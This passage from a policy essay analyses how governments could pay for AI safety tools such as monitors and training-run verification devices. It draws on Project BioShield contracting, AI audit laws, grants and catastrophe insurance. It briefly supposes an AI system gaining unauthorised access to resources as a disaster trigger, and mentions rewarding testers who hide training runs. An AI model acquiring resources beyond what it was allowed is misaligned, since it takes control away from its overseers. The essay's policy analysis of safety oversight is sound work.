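A retrofit device could pass a test written in 2026 and be useless by the time it arrived in 2029. The retrofits work because training currently requires much more communication between servers than inference does. According to the Alignment Forum essay, finding ways around the strictest measures would probably take at least a year without rapid AI-driven research. That estimate does not apply if AI can invent new training methods quickly.

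The government could keep the right to change the test. In *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*, DSIT says it will adapt the requirements for its new computer as technology advances. That makes sense for a buyer choosing between finished products, but a firm that has already started development would face the same problem as VaxGen, which had to do more work to qualify after the price was fixed.

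If the risk that the device becomes obsolete lowers the firm's chance of payment from 90% to 60%, the firm would need a margin of $526 million instead of $351 million. The government's expected payment towards that margin is the same either way, about $91 million after allowing for the chance that the device doesn't work or fails the test. Making the firm bear the risk therefore saves the government nothing on average, and a small firm that couldn't survive the loss would demand an even larger margin. But bearing the risk gives the firm a reason to design a device that engineers can update. A government might reasonably agree to pay if the device becomes obsolete in a way no design could have prevented, while requiring the seller to provide software updates.

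After the government has fixed the price, automated research may also make the device much cheaper to develop. If the development cost fell from $60 million to $20 million, a margin of $117 million would be enough, but the government would be paying three times that.

Falling costs can also delay the work. Suppose the firm expects that waiting a year will halve the development cost to $30 million, and the deadline allows the delay. Starting now is worth less than $2 million to the firm, but waiting is worth about $27 million. To remove this incentive, the government would have to cut the margin for delivery a year later from $360 million to about $186 million. It would have to guess this schedule in advance, and a price that fell too fast could stop the firm from starting at all. A rival reduces the incentive to wait, because a firm that waits may lose the order.

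Shorter rounds let the government update the test and the price. In 2004 DARPA, the American defence research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across a desert course, and no vehicle finished. It ran the contest again the next year with a $2 million prize, and five vehicles finished. Teams could reuse much of what they had learned.

Short rounds suit software and prototypes better than factories. If the government split the order into four yearly rounds of 2,500 devices at the same price, the first round would offer a margin of only $90 million. No firm would spend $60 million at these odds unless it trusted the government to hold the later rounds. BioShield had a similar weakness after 2013, when Congress began deciding its funding year by year.

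Staged prizes reduce how much a firm must risk before it learns whether its idea works. The government might pay for a device that passes a test on one rack, then for one that works across a small data centre, and place the large order last. Delaney suggests making prizes for partial results conditional on sharing the findings. This saves other teams from repeating the work, but it also helps the winner's rivals compete for the main order, so the winner will want a larger prize.

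An expert jury can recognise a good device that doesn't fit the specification, or reject one that passes an outdated test. Delaney worries that judging takes a lot of work and that contestants may try to impress the judges instead of doing the best research. A reader of the essay proposed a more radical use of juries, a $1 billion fund that would reward whoever had done most to make things go well in each of ten years. Ten juries, one a year for the next ten years, would judge each year's contributions, and each jury could award $10 million. Judges would know far more by then about which work had mattered. But a firm that requires a 15% annual return values $10 million in ten years at only about $2.5 million today, even if it is sure to win, and no bank would lend much against the opinion of a future jury.

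A jury would discourage investment less if it could add to the payment but not reduce it. The firm could count on the $360 million for passing the published test, and the jury could award a bonus if the device still worked against the newest training methods.

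## Could firms capture the programme or be paid for work they owed anyway?

Even if a government writes a sensible order for a safety tool, only one firm may be able to fill it. That firm then has some control over the price, quantity and specification, because the government can't easily buy elsewhere. BioShield ended up in this position. After HHS cancelled VaxGen's contract, every product in the Congressional Research Service's 2011 list of awards had a single maker.

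### Emergent and the anthrax vaccine

The government depended on Emergent before BioShield existed. The company, then called BioPort, bought the licence for the existing anthrax vaccine from the state of Michigan in 1998 for $25 million. It was the only American manufacturer of the vaccine. *Contracting of Anthrax Vaccine* (2000), an audit by the Defense Department's Inspector General, examined a renegotiated contract that gave BioPort more financial help.

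According to a House Oversight Committee letter to Emergent (2021), the vaccine's price rose from about $3.35 a dose in 1998 to about $28 by 2010 and over $30 by 2021. For most of the 2010s, the vaccine took nearly half the budget of the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's emergency store of medical supplies. When the FDA extended the vaccine's shelf life from three years to four, the government could have replaced a quarter fewer doses each year. But Emergent received about $30 million more for doses it had already delivered, and a higher price for later ones. Paying for a longer-lasting vaccine can be sensible because it gives the maker a reason to improve it, but a buyer with a second supplier could probably have kept more of the saving.

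Emergent defends the increase by saying that both the vaccine and its factory needed large, overdue investments when it bought them. Those investments could explain part of the increase. The committee asked Emergent for its production costs and net sales, which are needed to calculate how large that part is.

The committee also linked the spending to shortages of masks and ventilators in 2020. Robert Kadlec, the official who ran the stockpile, said he could have bought more of both if he had spent less on anthrax. But Congress could have given the stockpile a larger budget, and no ordinary reserve would have met the demand that year.

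Emergent lobbied to protect its sales. CIDRAP's *Newspaper says lobbying helped sink anthrax vaccine* reports that the company paid 52 lobbyists $5.29 million between 2004 and June 2007. They argued that VaxGen had not shown it could deliver, and that Emergent might stop making its own vaccine. The first argument was correct, and VaxGen's problems with stability and staffing are enough to explain its failure. But the second argument became much stronger once VaxGen had gone. The Federation of American Scientists puts VaxGen's losses at about $175 million, which would probably discourage other challengers.

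Officials also moved between the government and Emergent. Scientific American's *Anthrax vaccine* reports that Jerome Hauer, while at HHS in 2003, called a new vaccine the better long-term option. He later lobbied for Emergent. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis's *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021) reports that Emergent agreed to pay Kadlec $120,000 a year as a consultant from 2012 to 2015. He joined HHS in 2017 and awarded the company contracts worth billions of dollars. His January 2013 paper on BioShield appeared while he was a consultant, which is a reason to discount its argument for renewal, though not its count of contracts.

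This doesn't prove that the fees changed a decision, since any official would have had only one supplier to buy from. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *ASPR Did Not Consistently Comply With Federal Requirements* examined 28 of the biodefence office's 235 research contracts and found that the office had not always followed federal contracting rules. Auditors chose the sample by judgement, so it can't show how often the office broke the rules overall, and breaking a procedural rule doesn't necessarily mean favouring a firm.

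### Paying Emergent to be ready

In 2012 HHS gave Emergent $163 million to expand its Baltimore plant so that the company could make 50 million doses of pandemic flu vaccine within four months. Emergent had until June 2020 to show that it could, and missed the deadline. In May 2020, before that deadline, HHS signed a further contract that partly paid again for readiness it had already tried to buy. The contract was eventually worth $651 million, of which $542 million was for reserving capacity at Baltimore and two other sites.

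HHS owed Emergent about $27 million a month for reserved manufacturing capacity, whether or not the plants made anything. Emergent's finance chief told investors that the reservations themselves cost the company very little. In June 2020 a government adviser warned that Emergent's Baltimore plant was inadequately staffed. Early in 2021 the plant contaminated up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's COVID vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's.

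HHS ended its contract with Emergent BioSolutions in November 2021 after paying $330 million, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Committees' Report on Emergent BioSolutions Uncovers Extensive Vaccine Manufacturing Failures* (2022). It had paid VaxGen far less, because VaxGen was to be paid on delivery. The committee counted nearly 400 million destroyed doses, and the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) later put the total at 525 million.

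Emergent told the FDA that suddenly moving to full production of two vaccines had strained a plant that had never run at full capacity. This is believable, but the government had been paying for the ability to expand suddenly. The 2022 report also cites an email saying that employees removed warning tags from some batches before an FDA visit "to avoid drawing attention". A company spokesman replied that Emergent had been "forthcoming with the FDA", according to KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*.

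These reports came from Democrats investigating a Republican administration's contract, though they rely heavily on inspection records and the company's own emails. They don't refute the case for buying capacity early in a pandemic, but HHS could have made each month's fee depend on a recent clean inspection.

### SIGA and the smallpox drug

In SIGA's case, the government itself ruled out competition. In October 2010 HHS planned to give SIGA a contract worth up to $2.8 billion, after a competition open only to small businesses. A rival, Chimerix, protested, and the Small Business Administration agreed that SIGA was too big because of its ties to the billionaire Ronald Perelman's holding company. HHS could have turned to Chimerix or let companies of any size bid. Instead it invited only SIGA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cost, need questioned in $433-million smallpox drug deal* (2011).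 HHS argued that nobody else could supply a drug within five years, a claim one of its own contracting officers called "a stretch".

HHS's negotiators wanted to pay about $170 per course of treatment. SIGA replied that its costs were irrelevant and that the price should reflect the drug's value. After SIGA's chief executive complained, HHS replaced its lead negotiator, and the final price was about $255. Over 1.7 million courses, the difference was about $145 million. The true figure may be a little lower, because HHS's *BARDA supports first Project BioShield contract for smallpox drug* (2011) says the contract also covered late-stage development.

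An HHS official called SIGA's projected profit of 180% "outrageous". A high profit can be reasonable if the product was likely to fail, and SIGA still faced real risk because FDA staff saw no clear way to approve the drug. But the government had already put $115 million into the drug, and a firm that has received so much push funding needs to earn less from the sale.

Perelman was a large Democratic donor, and SIGA's chief executive sat on a federal biodefence advisory board until January 2011. SIGA denied lobbying for the contract, and the official in charge said HHS had awarded it strictly on merit. ABC News' *Senate Democrat Seeks Investigation of Obama’s No-Bid Contract for Smallpox Drug* (2011) reports that Democratic Senator Claire McCaskill asked HHS's inspector general to investigate. The evidence doesn't show that donations affected the award. HHS may simply have wanted the drug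 badly and left itself with no other supplier.

Chimerix protested the second award too. Taylor (2011), in *Chimerix drops BARDA protest after contract modification*, reports that Chimerix withdrew the protest when HHS gave up an option to buy up to 12 million more courses. This limited the contract to $433 million. A losing bidder, using its right to protest, had limited the government's commitment to SIGA more than the government's own negotiators had.

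The drug won approval, and HHS (2018) bought more of it, calling it the world's first approved smallpox drug. Separately, a Delaware judge ordered SIGA to pay PharmAthene $113.1 million for failing to sign a licence agreement, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. That dispute was over which company should profit from the drug, not over the government's price.

HHS still depends on SIGA. In *Tecovirimat* (2025), a notice of another planned award without competition, HHS asks for SIGA's drug by name and says that continued buying is necessary to sustain production. Earlier purchases had become a reason for later ones. SIGA also depends on HHS. According to SIGA Technologies' *SIGA Reports Financial Results for Three and Nine Months* (2026), the company had filled its last order under the old American contract, was still negotiating a new one, and had product sales of $0.2 million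 for the quarter.

### What differs in AI

A frontier developer would have less reason than SIGA to fight for the money. SIGA had one main product and, at first, one possible customer. A $500 million order matters much less to a company with billions in revenue. The developer would have more reason to fight over the specification, because a government's test for a good monitor could become a legal requirement or influence what a court considers reasonable care. Every developer would want a say in that test. Developers' staff know the models best, and outsiders may struggle to tell good technical advice from self-interest.

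Developers also control what outside toolmakers can test. VaxGen didn't need Emergent's permission to test a vaccine, but the maker of a monitor needs access to the latest models, whose owners may be selling monitors of their own. Without refusing access outright, a developer could offer an older version, limit the number of queries or take months to reply. For a monitor with the same costs and timing as the verification device, if poor access cut the chance of success from 30% to 15%, the government would have to promise a margin of $676 million instead of $338 million. Models that anyone can download are a partial substitute, as long as a tool that works on them also works on the closed ones.

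Finally, a developer might sell the government a tool for checking developers. It would profit from a lenient tool both as the seller and as a company that has to pass the check. Emergent was in a milder version of this position, because its customer, HHS, is also the FDA's parent department. The FDA still stopped production at Emergent's Baltimore plant, so an independent inspector can work inside a government that is also the buyer.

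The government may have more suppliers to choose from for AI monitoring software than for vaccines, because a small company can write a monitor without building a factory. The danger of depending on a single supplier is greater for verification hardware, which may need cooperation from the few companies that design AI chips.

### Paying for work that would happen anyway

The monitor in the earlier liability example prevents $25 million of harm on average. Suppose a government pays developers $10 million each to install it. If six in ten would have installed it anyway, each additional monitor costs the government $25 million, as much as the harm it prevents. If eight in ten would have installed it anyway, each additional monitor costs $50 million. Most of that money goes to the developers' shareholders, so society doesn't lose all of it, but the government could have spent it on a tool that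 nobody else would buy.

A developer may already owe the work under a law or an earlier contract, or may have promised to do it, as the companies that signed the White House accord promised outside audits. Since nobody can enforce the accord in court, a payment might produce an audit that wouldn't otherwise happen. But it would also show companies that they can earn money by being slow to keep a promise.

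A government could pay only for work beyond what the law and earlier promises require. This is hard because only the developer knows what safety work it had already planned, and it can move its own safety budget elsewhere once it receives public money. Buying from independent toolmakers partly avoids this problem, since a start-up with no other customer is less likely to have built the tool anyway. But if the government gives the tool to developers for free, the tool may still replace one they would have bought.

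### Paying for delay

A programme can also make safety worse before it starts. Suppose a developer finds a flaw in its model that costs it $12 million a year in expected losses and costs everyone else $50 million. The repair costs $10 million, so the developer would normally make it at once. But if it hears that the government may start paying $30 million next year for such repairs, and it sees more than a 40% chance of getting the money, it does better to wait. That year's delay exposes the public to another $50 million of expected harm.

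This danger is theoretical, and the disputes over Emergent and SIGA did not involve it. The danger is greatest when a developer repairs its own model, because the developer may be the only one who knows about the flaw.

The government could discourage firms from delaying work by paying for finished work as well, but it would then be paying for things they had already done. A reasonable compromise is to accept any work completed after the government announces the programme, even if contracts come much later. Firms that hear rumours before the announcement could still delay. For known flaws in a developer's own products, it would be better to pay nothing and leave the developer liable for any harm that occurs before it fixes them.

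### Paying private regulators

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, use game theory to study a related problem. In their model, AI companies must hire a private regulator that the government has licensed. Regulators first choose whether to spend money on good methods for detecting unsafe work. Companies see that choice and then decide how safe to be. A company that skips safety develops its system faster but has to slow down if a regulator catches it.

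Without government money, good detection costs a regulator more than it earns. The effect of a payment depends on what triggers it. Suppose good detection costs 1 per company, the government pays 2, a poor regulator detects nothing, and companies behave safely only if their regulator is good.

| When the government pays | Good regulator earns | Poor regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 2 |
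| Only when the regulator catches an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Always, unless the regulator missed something it should have caught | 1 | 0 |

Bova and colleagues call the second scheme a bounty incentive and the third a vigilant incentive. Under a bounty, a good regulator loses money because it deters companies from unsafe behaviour and so has nobody to catch. The vigilant incentive rewards the regulator for that deterrence. They recommend moderate payments unless the possible harm to outsiders is large, because strict regulation also slows companies down when the risk is low.

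The vigilant scheme works only if the government finds out about the failures. With the numbers in the table, it would have to discover more than half of them, since otherwise a poor regulator would earn more than a good one. In the theory, the government also sets the payments from outside, so companies can't lobby it. The simulations have 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, but a real market for frontier models has only a few developers, and a regulator that lost one client might lose much of its income.

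A purchase guarantee should not pay a monitor's maker for each dangerous act the monitor catches in use, because the maker would then earn least from a monitor that deterred all such acts. Rewarding attackers who hide training runs during a test is different, because the test organisers want those attacks to happen.

### Safeguards and their costs

Independent experts could write the specification. Ten specialists paid $1 million each for a year would cost 2% of a $500 million order, which is worth paying if they prevent one bad clause. Finding people who know frontier models and have no ties to a developer would be harder. A ban on recent employees and consultants would shrink an already small pool, and a short ban might achieve little. Kadlec's consultancy for Emergent ended in 2015 and the company received the large smallpox vaccine award in 2019, so a two-year ban would have expired.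 A permanent rule against deciding on a former client's contracts would have worked better without keeping him out of the job.

Having two suppliers is the most direct protection, but it is very expensive for a difficult product. If two firms tried to build the verification device and shared the sales when both succeeded, the promised margin would have to rise from $338 million to $398 million, and the chance of both succeeding would still be only 9%. To get a better than even chance of two working devices, the government would need six firms and a promise of about $689 million. A cheaper option is for the government to reserve the right to license the winning design to a second manufacturer if the first raises its price beyond an agreed limit. Firms would want more money to accept this term, and the second manufacturer would still need time to learn to make the device.

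Guaranteed model access would help outside toolmakers compete. A government could require any developer that bids to give its rivals the same version of the model, at the same time and with the same number of queries. The main drawback is security, since each outsider with deep access adds a way for the model to be stolen or misused. Toolmakers could instead send their software to a secure laboratory that runs it on the model, though debugging would be slower. If proper access doubled their chance of success, the promise could be $338 million smaller, so the government could afford to spend a lot on such a laboratory.

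Barring frontier developers from bidding would remove the conflict of interest that arises when a company sells a tool whose checks it must pass. It could also exclude the most capable bidder. A promise of $203 million would be enough for a developer with a 50% chance of building the tool, but an outsider with a 30% chance would need $338 million. The exclusion is probably worth the extra money for evaluations and verification devices, where the buyer needs an independent answer, but not for software that protects hospitals. It would have to cover subsidiaries and close partners, as the small-business rule did when it disqualified SIGA. HHS then avoided that rule by starting again without competition, so the law would need to stop agencies from doing the same.

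Published prices would let legislators and rivals see a bad deal sooner. In 2011 neither HHS nor SIGA would disclose the price per course or the profit margin, and a financial analyst had to estimate the price by dividing the total by the number of courses. The government should also publish how much push funding each product has received. Secrecy sometimes helps a buyer, since a firm may refuse a discount if its other customers would see it and demand the same. When there are only two bidders, published prices also make it easier for them to avoid undercutting each other. If only one firm sells the product, publishing the price may not lower it much.

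An expiry date makes the government reconsider whether it still needs the product, which suits AI tools because they can become obsolete quickly. But the date should apply only to new contracts, or firms will value the promise less from the start. Expiry also gives the government little bargaining power if it can't do without the supplier. SIGA's wait for a new contract in 2026 was costly for the company, but HHS would have no other approved source of the drug if SIGA stopped production.

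## Would grants, legal duties or compulsory insurance do more?

A purchase guarantee can leave a government dependent on one firm, and it suits only tools that someone can specify in advance. Grants need a much looser specification, while legal duties and compulsory insurance make AI developers pay instead of taxpayers. Grants look better for early research, and legal duties for routine testing and audits. In theory, insurance could do the most to reduce catastrophic risks, but the evidence that insurers reduce harm is mixed.

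| Policy | Who pays | Who loses if a tool doesn't work | What the government must specify | How soon it could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase guarantee | Taxpayers, after success | The toolmaker | A test for the finished product | Years, since the firm must first develop the product |
| Grant | Taxpayers and any co-funders | The funder | A research area | Awards within months, results later |
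| Legal duty | Developers | The toolmaker, and developers that bought the tool | What counts as compliance | A year or two after a law passes |
| Compulsory private insurance | Developers, through premiums | The toolmaker, and insurers if a disaster follows | Which harms, and how much cover | Probably several years |
| Government disaster insurance | Developers, through fees | The toolmaker, and taxpayers if a disaster follows | Which disasters, and what they would cost | After a law and a first survey of experts |
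| Catastrophe bonds | Developers, through payments to investors | The toolmaker, and investors if a disaster follows | Nothing, unless the law makes cover compulsory | Small issues need no new law |

### Grants attract researchers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems act as intended. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, for a total of £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. An earlier programme, on protecting infrastructure and other systems that use AI, drew over 300 applications for 20 grants of up to £200,000, according to the institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*.

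BioShield's first anthrax contract attracted four bids, compared with 800 applications for the grants. This comparison makes grants look more attractive than they are, because a grant applicant risks only the time it takes to apply. Most of the applications also failed a first assessment of relevance, feasibility and the team's ability, so the number of credible applicants may be closer to 100. Funding everyone on the shortlist at the average award would have cost about £45 million. More money would probably have bought more research, but not eight or ten times as much.

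It is also unclear how many applicants were companies. Businesses applied to the infrastructure programme, but the three alignment projects that the institute describes in detail come from a non-profit and from academics at Yale, MIT and Stanford. One is about the economics of what an AI system should remember or forget, and another is about making the results of training more predictable. No government could have written a purchase order for either. But with a maximum award of £1 million, the programme couldn't have paid for the hypothetical verification device, which costs $60 million to develop. The applicant numbers therefore show that money alone attracts researchers, but they are little evidence of whether it attracts firms to build products.

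Grants can start and stop quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) scheduled applications to open on 30 July and decisions to be announced by 19 November, less than four months later. When the institute announced the awards, it expected to open another round that summer. Its *The Alignment Project* page later said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A researcher thinking of leaving a secure job to work on alignment would want more certainty about future funding.

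OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also funders. This suggests that developers will pay for shared research when others pay too, which eases the spillover problem. Funding the research could also let them influence which questions researchers study, though there is no sign that they have done so, and expert reviewers assessed the full proposals.

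### How a legal duty creates customers

If a law requires every large developer to have an outside audit, auditors get paying customers without the government buying anything. The duty also applies to all competitors, so a careful developer doesn't fall behind by paying for the audit.

Illinois enacted such a law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in July 2026. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. From January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier AI safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may not make payment depend on the result, and it must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that neither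 California's nor New York's frontier AI law has an equivalent audit requirement.

This should create steady work for auditors, but only a few companies are large enough to need them. If eight developers each paid $3 million a year, the market would be worth $24 million a year. That could support several small audit firms, but it wouldn't justify developing the verification device.

The law creates much less demand for other safety tools. Each developer writes its own plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the plan and met the law's other requirements. If the plan promises a monitor, the developer has to install one. A developer that doesn't want a monitor can leave it out of the plan, or remove it later and publish a justification. Illinois therefore didn't have to specify what makes a good monitor, but the law doesn't guarantee that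 any developer will buy one.

The strength of a legal duty depends on the penalty for breaching it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports fines of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million, which only the state's attorney general can seek. A developer that cared only about a single $1 million fine wouldn't pay $3 million for an audit or $10 million for a monitor. The bad publicity from openly skipping a compulsory audit might matter more than the fine. An auditor's fee can't depend on the result, but the developer chooses its auditor each year, so the auditor still has some reason to be lenient.

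California has done more to regulate AI auditors than to create demand for their work. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises a law that sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from selling the audits it covers. An early version covered only audits that some other state law requires, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If the final law has the same scope, the register creates no demand by itself, and Illinois audits may fall outside it.

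The register could still help buyers avoid bad auditors, since the state can remove anyone who breaks its rules. But one of those rules seems to have become weaker. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, while the summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking one during the audit. That would leave auditors with a reason to go easy on a developer they hope to work for later.

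California's SB 813, which takes effect in January 2027, will recognise independent organisations that assess AI systems. Senator McNerney's office describes the scheme as voluntary, so these organisations will have to find their own customers.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess their models' risks. This creates demand for evaluations, but developers may be able to do much of that work with their own staff. Independent toolmakers gain more from a rule that requires someone outside the company to do it. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires outside audits for online content, and the law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois audit as part of the same trend.

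### The case for compulsory insurance

Insurance creates moral hazard, but an insurer wants to avoid paying claims, so it may inspect its customers, charge risky ones more, or require certain precautions as a condition of coverage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance can reduce harm overall if companies had poor incentives to begin with and the insurer does enough to offset the moral hazard.

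Trout thinks frontier developers have poor incentives because of competition, spillovers and the limits on what a developer could pay. Trout adds that a serious accident at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation, and that founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

The effect of compulsory insurance depends heavily on its design. Trout thinks a broad rule requiring many companies to carry about $100 million of insurance would probably achieve little. Insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes where they could, and wait for losses before learning much about the risk. The largest developers would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and so provide no outside check.

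Trout instead recommends requiring only the few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, and barring them from using captives (insurers owned by the company they insure). One specialised insurer would then probably cover them all. It could be a mutual, which is a non-profit insurer that the developers jointly own, or an association that the government requires insurers to form. A single insurer would keep most of the benefit of any safety research it paid for, because it would have no competitors to copy it.

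The monitor from the earlier liability example costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $5 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The table shows how much the monitor would save each developer, in millions of dollars, if premiums equal expected claims and the developer pays for damage above its insurance cover until its assets run out.

| Developer | No insurance | $100 million of cover, premium based on risk | $2 billion of cover, premium based on risk | $2 billion of cover, premium based on revenue |
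|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay for the whole disaster | 25 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Has $1 billion in assets | 5 | 5.5 | 15 | 5 |

A large policy with risk-based premiums gives the smaller developer enough reason to buy the monitor, but a small policy does not. In this calculation, insurance gives the richer developer no extra reason to buy it, because that developer already expected to pay in full. Insurance would help there only by correcting other mistakes, such as overconfidence. If the insurer sets premiums by revenue, the smaller developer gains no reason to buy the monitor, and the richer one loses some of its incentive.

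Developers would struggle to find insurers willing to sell the cover. Trout reports from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover, for an annual premium of about 6–10% of the maximum payout, but that the market would probably fail much beyond $500 million. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. OpenAI or Anthropic could afford that, but a developer with $1 billion in assets would spend a fifth of its assets on the first year's premium.

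*The coverage gap*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports a similar estimate from Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon. He thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400–500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a fault in one widely used model.

### Do insurers reduce harm?

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that compulsory insurance would do more about most AI risks, because of what happened in cyber insurance. Companies rarely had to report attacks, so insurers had little data, and attackers kept changing their methods. When ransomware claims jumped unexpectedly in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

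Insurers also found it hard to tell which customers had good security. They relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details, and brokers and customers pressed them to keep the checks light. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, as in the last column of the table. Some insurers supplied lawyers who kept the findings of investigations out of later lawsuits. This limited liability but did not prevent further attacks.

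Trout (2026) accepts much of this in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* but thinks cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic requirements, such as a second form of identification at login. CSIS, an American think tank, is less positive in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, saying that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify risk properly.

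Trout also gives older examples. After American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000.

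The nuclear estimate is good evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster with little data. It doesn't show that they can tell which of two AI monitors works better, which a toolmaker needs them to know. The fall in workplace injuries is harder to interpret, because machinery and working practices also changed over those two decades. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although it didn't fund the research behind either article.

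Cyber insurance is better evidence about a broad insurance requirement than about the one Trout prefers, because it had many competing insurers and thousands of customers. Under Trout's proposal, a single insurer would have $2 billion at stake on each of five developers and could afford to send engineers to all of them. But nobody has tried that arrangement for AI. Trout notes that when liability depends on negligence, courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry. A single insurer could then save money by keeping the whole industry's standards low. Strict liability would remove that incentive, so the proposal works best alongside a change in liability law.

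### Insurance from the government or investors

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed a government scheme for disasters too large for private insurers. Developers would have to pay a risk-based fee for each large training run, and the government would cover the damages. If the fee equalled the expected harm, the developer in the example would pay $50 million without the monitor and $25 million with it. It would therefore buy the monitor even if it could not have paid for the disaster itself.

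Each expert surveyed would estimate the risk and predict how the others would answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than the experts predicted. People who hold a view tend to expect more agreement with it than other people do, so an honest answer has the best chance of being more common than predicted. This method, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, rewards honesty only if respondents expect most of the others to be honest. The survey would therefore include far more independent experts than developers, and the government could ignore a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee.

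Honest experts can still be wrong, and because disasters are rare, they would have few chances to discover their errors. They would also have to judge each developer's precautions separately, because a fee based only on computing power would be the same with or without the monitor. The old nuclear indemnity fees were similar, since they depended on a plant's power output.

The fees would help pay for safety research, with the government adding more to projects that several developers support. In the standard version of this method, quadratic funding, a project that receives contributions $c_1, c_2, \dots$ gets a total of

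$$\left(\sqrt{c_1} + \sqrt{c_2} + \dots\right)^2$$

If five developers give $1 million each, the project gets $25 million, of which $20 million is public money. If one developer gives $5 million, the project gets only that $5 million. The rule rewards research that helps the whole industry, but five developers could easily agree to support each other's favourite projects and collect the extra money. Trout proposes policing such collusion and says that both methods need more testing.

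Catastrophe bonds, which insurers use for hurricanes, raise the money from investors instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests adapting them for AI. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive yearly payments from the developer. If a defined disaster happens, the fund pays out and the investors lose some or all of their money. Because the fund already holds the money, it can pay even if the developer goes bankrupt.

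The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and want 10–14% in return. Five developers paying $10 million each could then support $350–500 million of cover. That would pay for at most a tenth of the damage in the $5 billion example, though the market could later grow to $3–5 billion, according to the article.

The yearly payment would depend partly on an independent safety index, so that safer developers paid less. If a monitor halved the expected loss and the index fully reflected this, a developer paying $10 million would save about $5 million a year. This is only half the monitor's price, so the bond alone wouldn't justify buying it. The index also doesn't exist yet. Investors might demand more than 14%, because an AI disaster would probably hit their AI shares at the same time.

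Another problem is deciding when the bond pays. A court ruling is accurate but slow. A measurable trigger, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of resources, is faster but might not cover the disaster that happens.

### Which combinations make sense?

A legal duty and a purchase guarantee can cover each other's weaknesses. Suppose a law will require data centres to fit 10,000 of the verification devices, at the $50,000 price from the earlier order. The maker would earn a margin of $360 million. But if it thinks the law has only a 60% chance of still being in force in three years, it would need a margin of $526 million, so it won't start.

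The government could promise to pay the maker's $36,000 margin on each device if lawmakers repeal the duty or a court strikes it down. If the maker thinks the government has a 90% chance of keeping this promise, its overall chance of getting paid rises to 96%, and a margin of $329 million is enough. The promise would cost the government about $42 million on average, compared with $144 million for buying the devices itself. Data centres would pay for the devices in most cases where they worked.

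The purchase guarantee needs to start before the legal duty, because a duty to use a device that nobody sells would either shut down data centres or go unenforced. The duty could begin a year after the first device passes the test. The first seller would then have a captive market, so the guarantee should cap the price of later private sales, much as the pneumococcal fund did for vaccines. Developers that wanted to delay the duty would also have a reason to deny the toolmaker access to their systems, which makes guaranteed access more important.

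Grants can come before either policy. A government could fund several early designs, write the specification once it knows what is possible, and then promise to buy. For alignment methods that nobody can yet specify, it may never be able to make that promise and would have to rely mainly on grants.

Compulsory insurance could help identify useless tools. The vaccine models required a small payment from a user who was separate from the buyer and could judge the product. An insurer with $2 billion at risk is a plausible substitute for that user. The government could withhold part of the purchase price until the insurer lowered its premiums for developers that used the tool. A mutual insurer would be less suitable because its owners would be the developers that the tool checks.

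Reporting rules would improve any insurance scheme, and Schwarcz and Wolff prefer them to relying on liability. The Illinois law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. But those reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the state will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2029. An insurer would learn more from the published audits, or from a rule that gave it confidential access to the incident reports.

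Liability protection works poorly alongside compulsory insurance. If a safe harbour exempts a certified developer from all claims, its liability insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to inspect it. A liability cap equal to the required insurance would still give the insurer a reason to inspect the developer, but only to limit the part of the damage that it covers.
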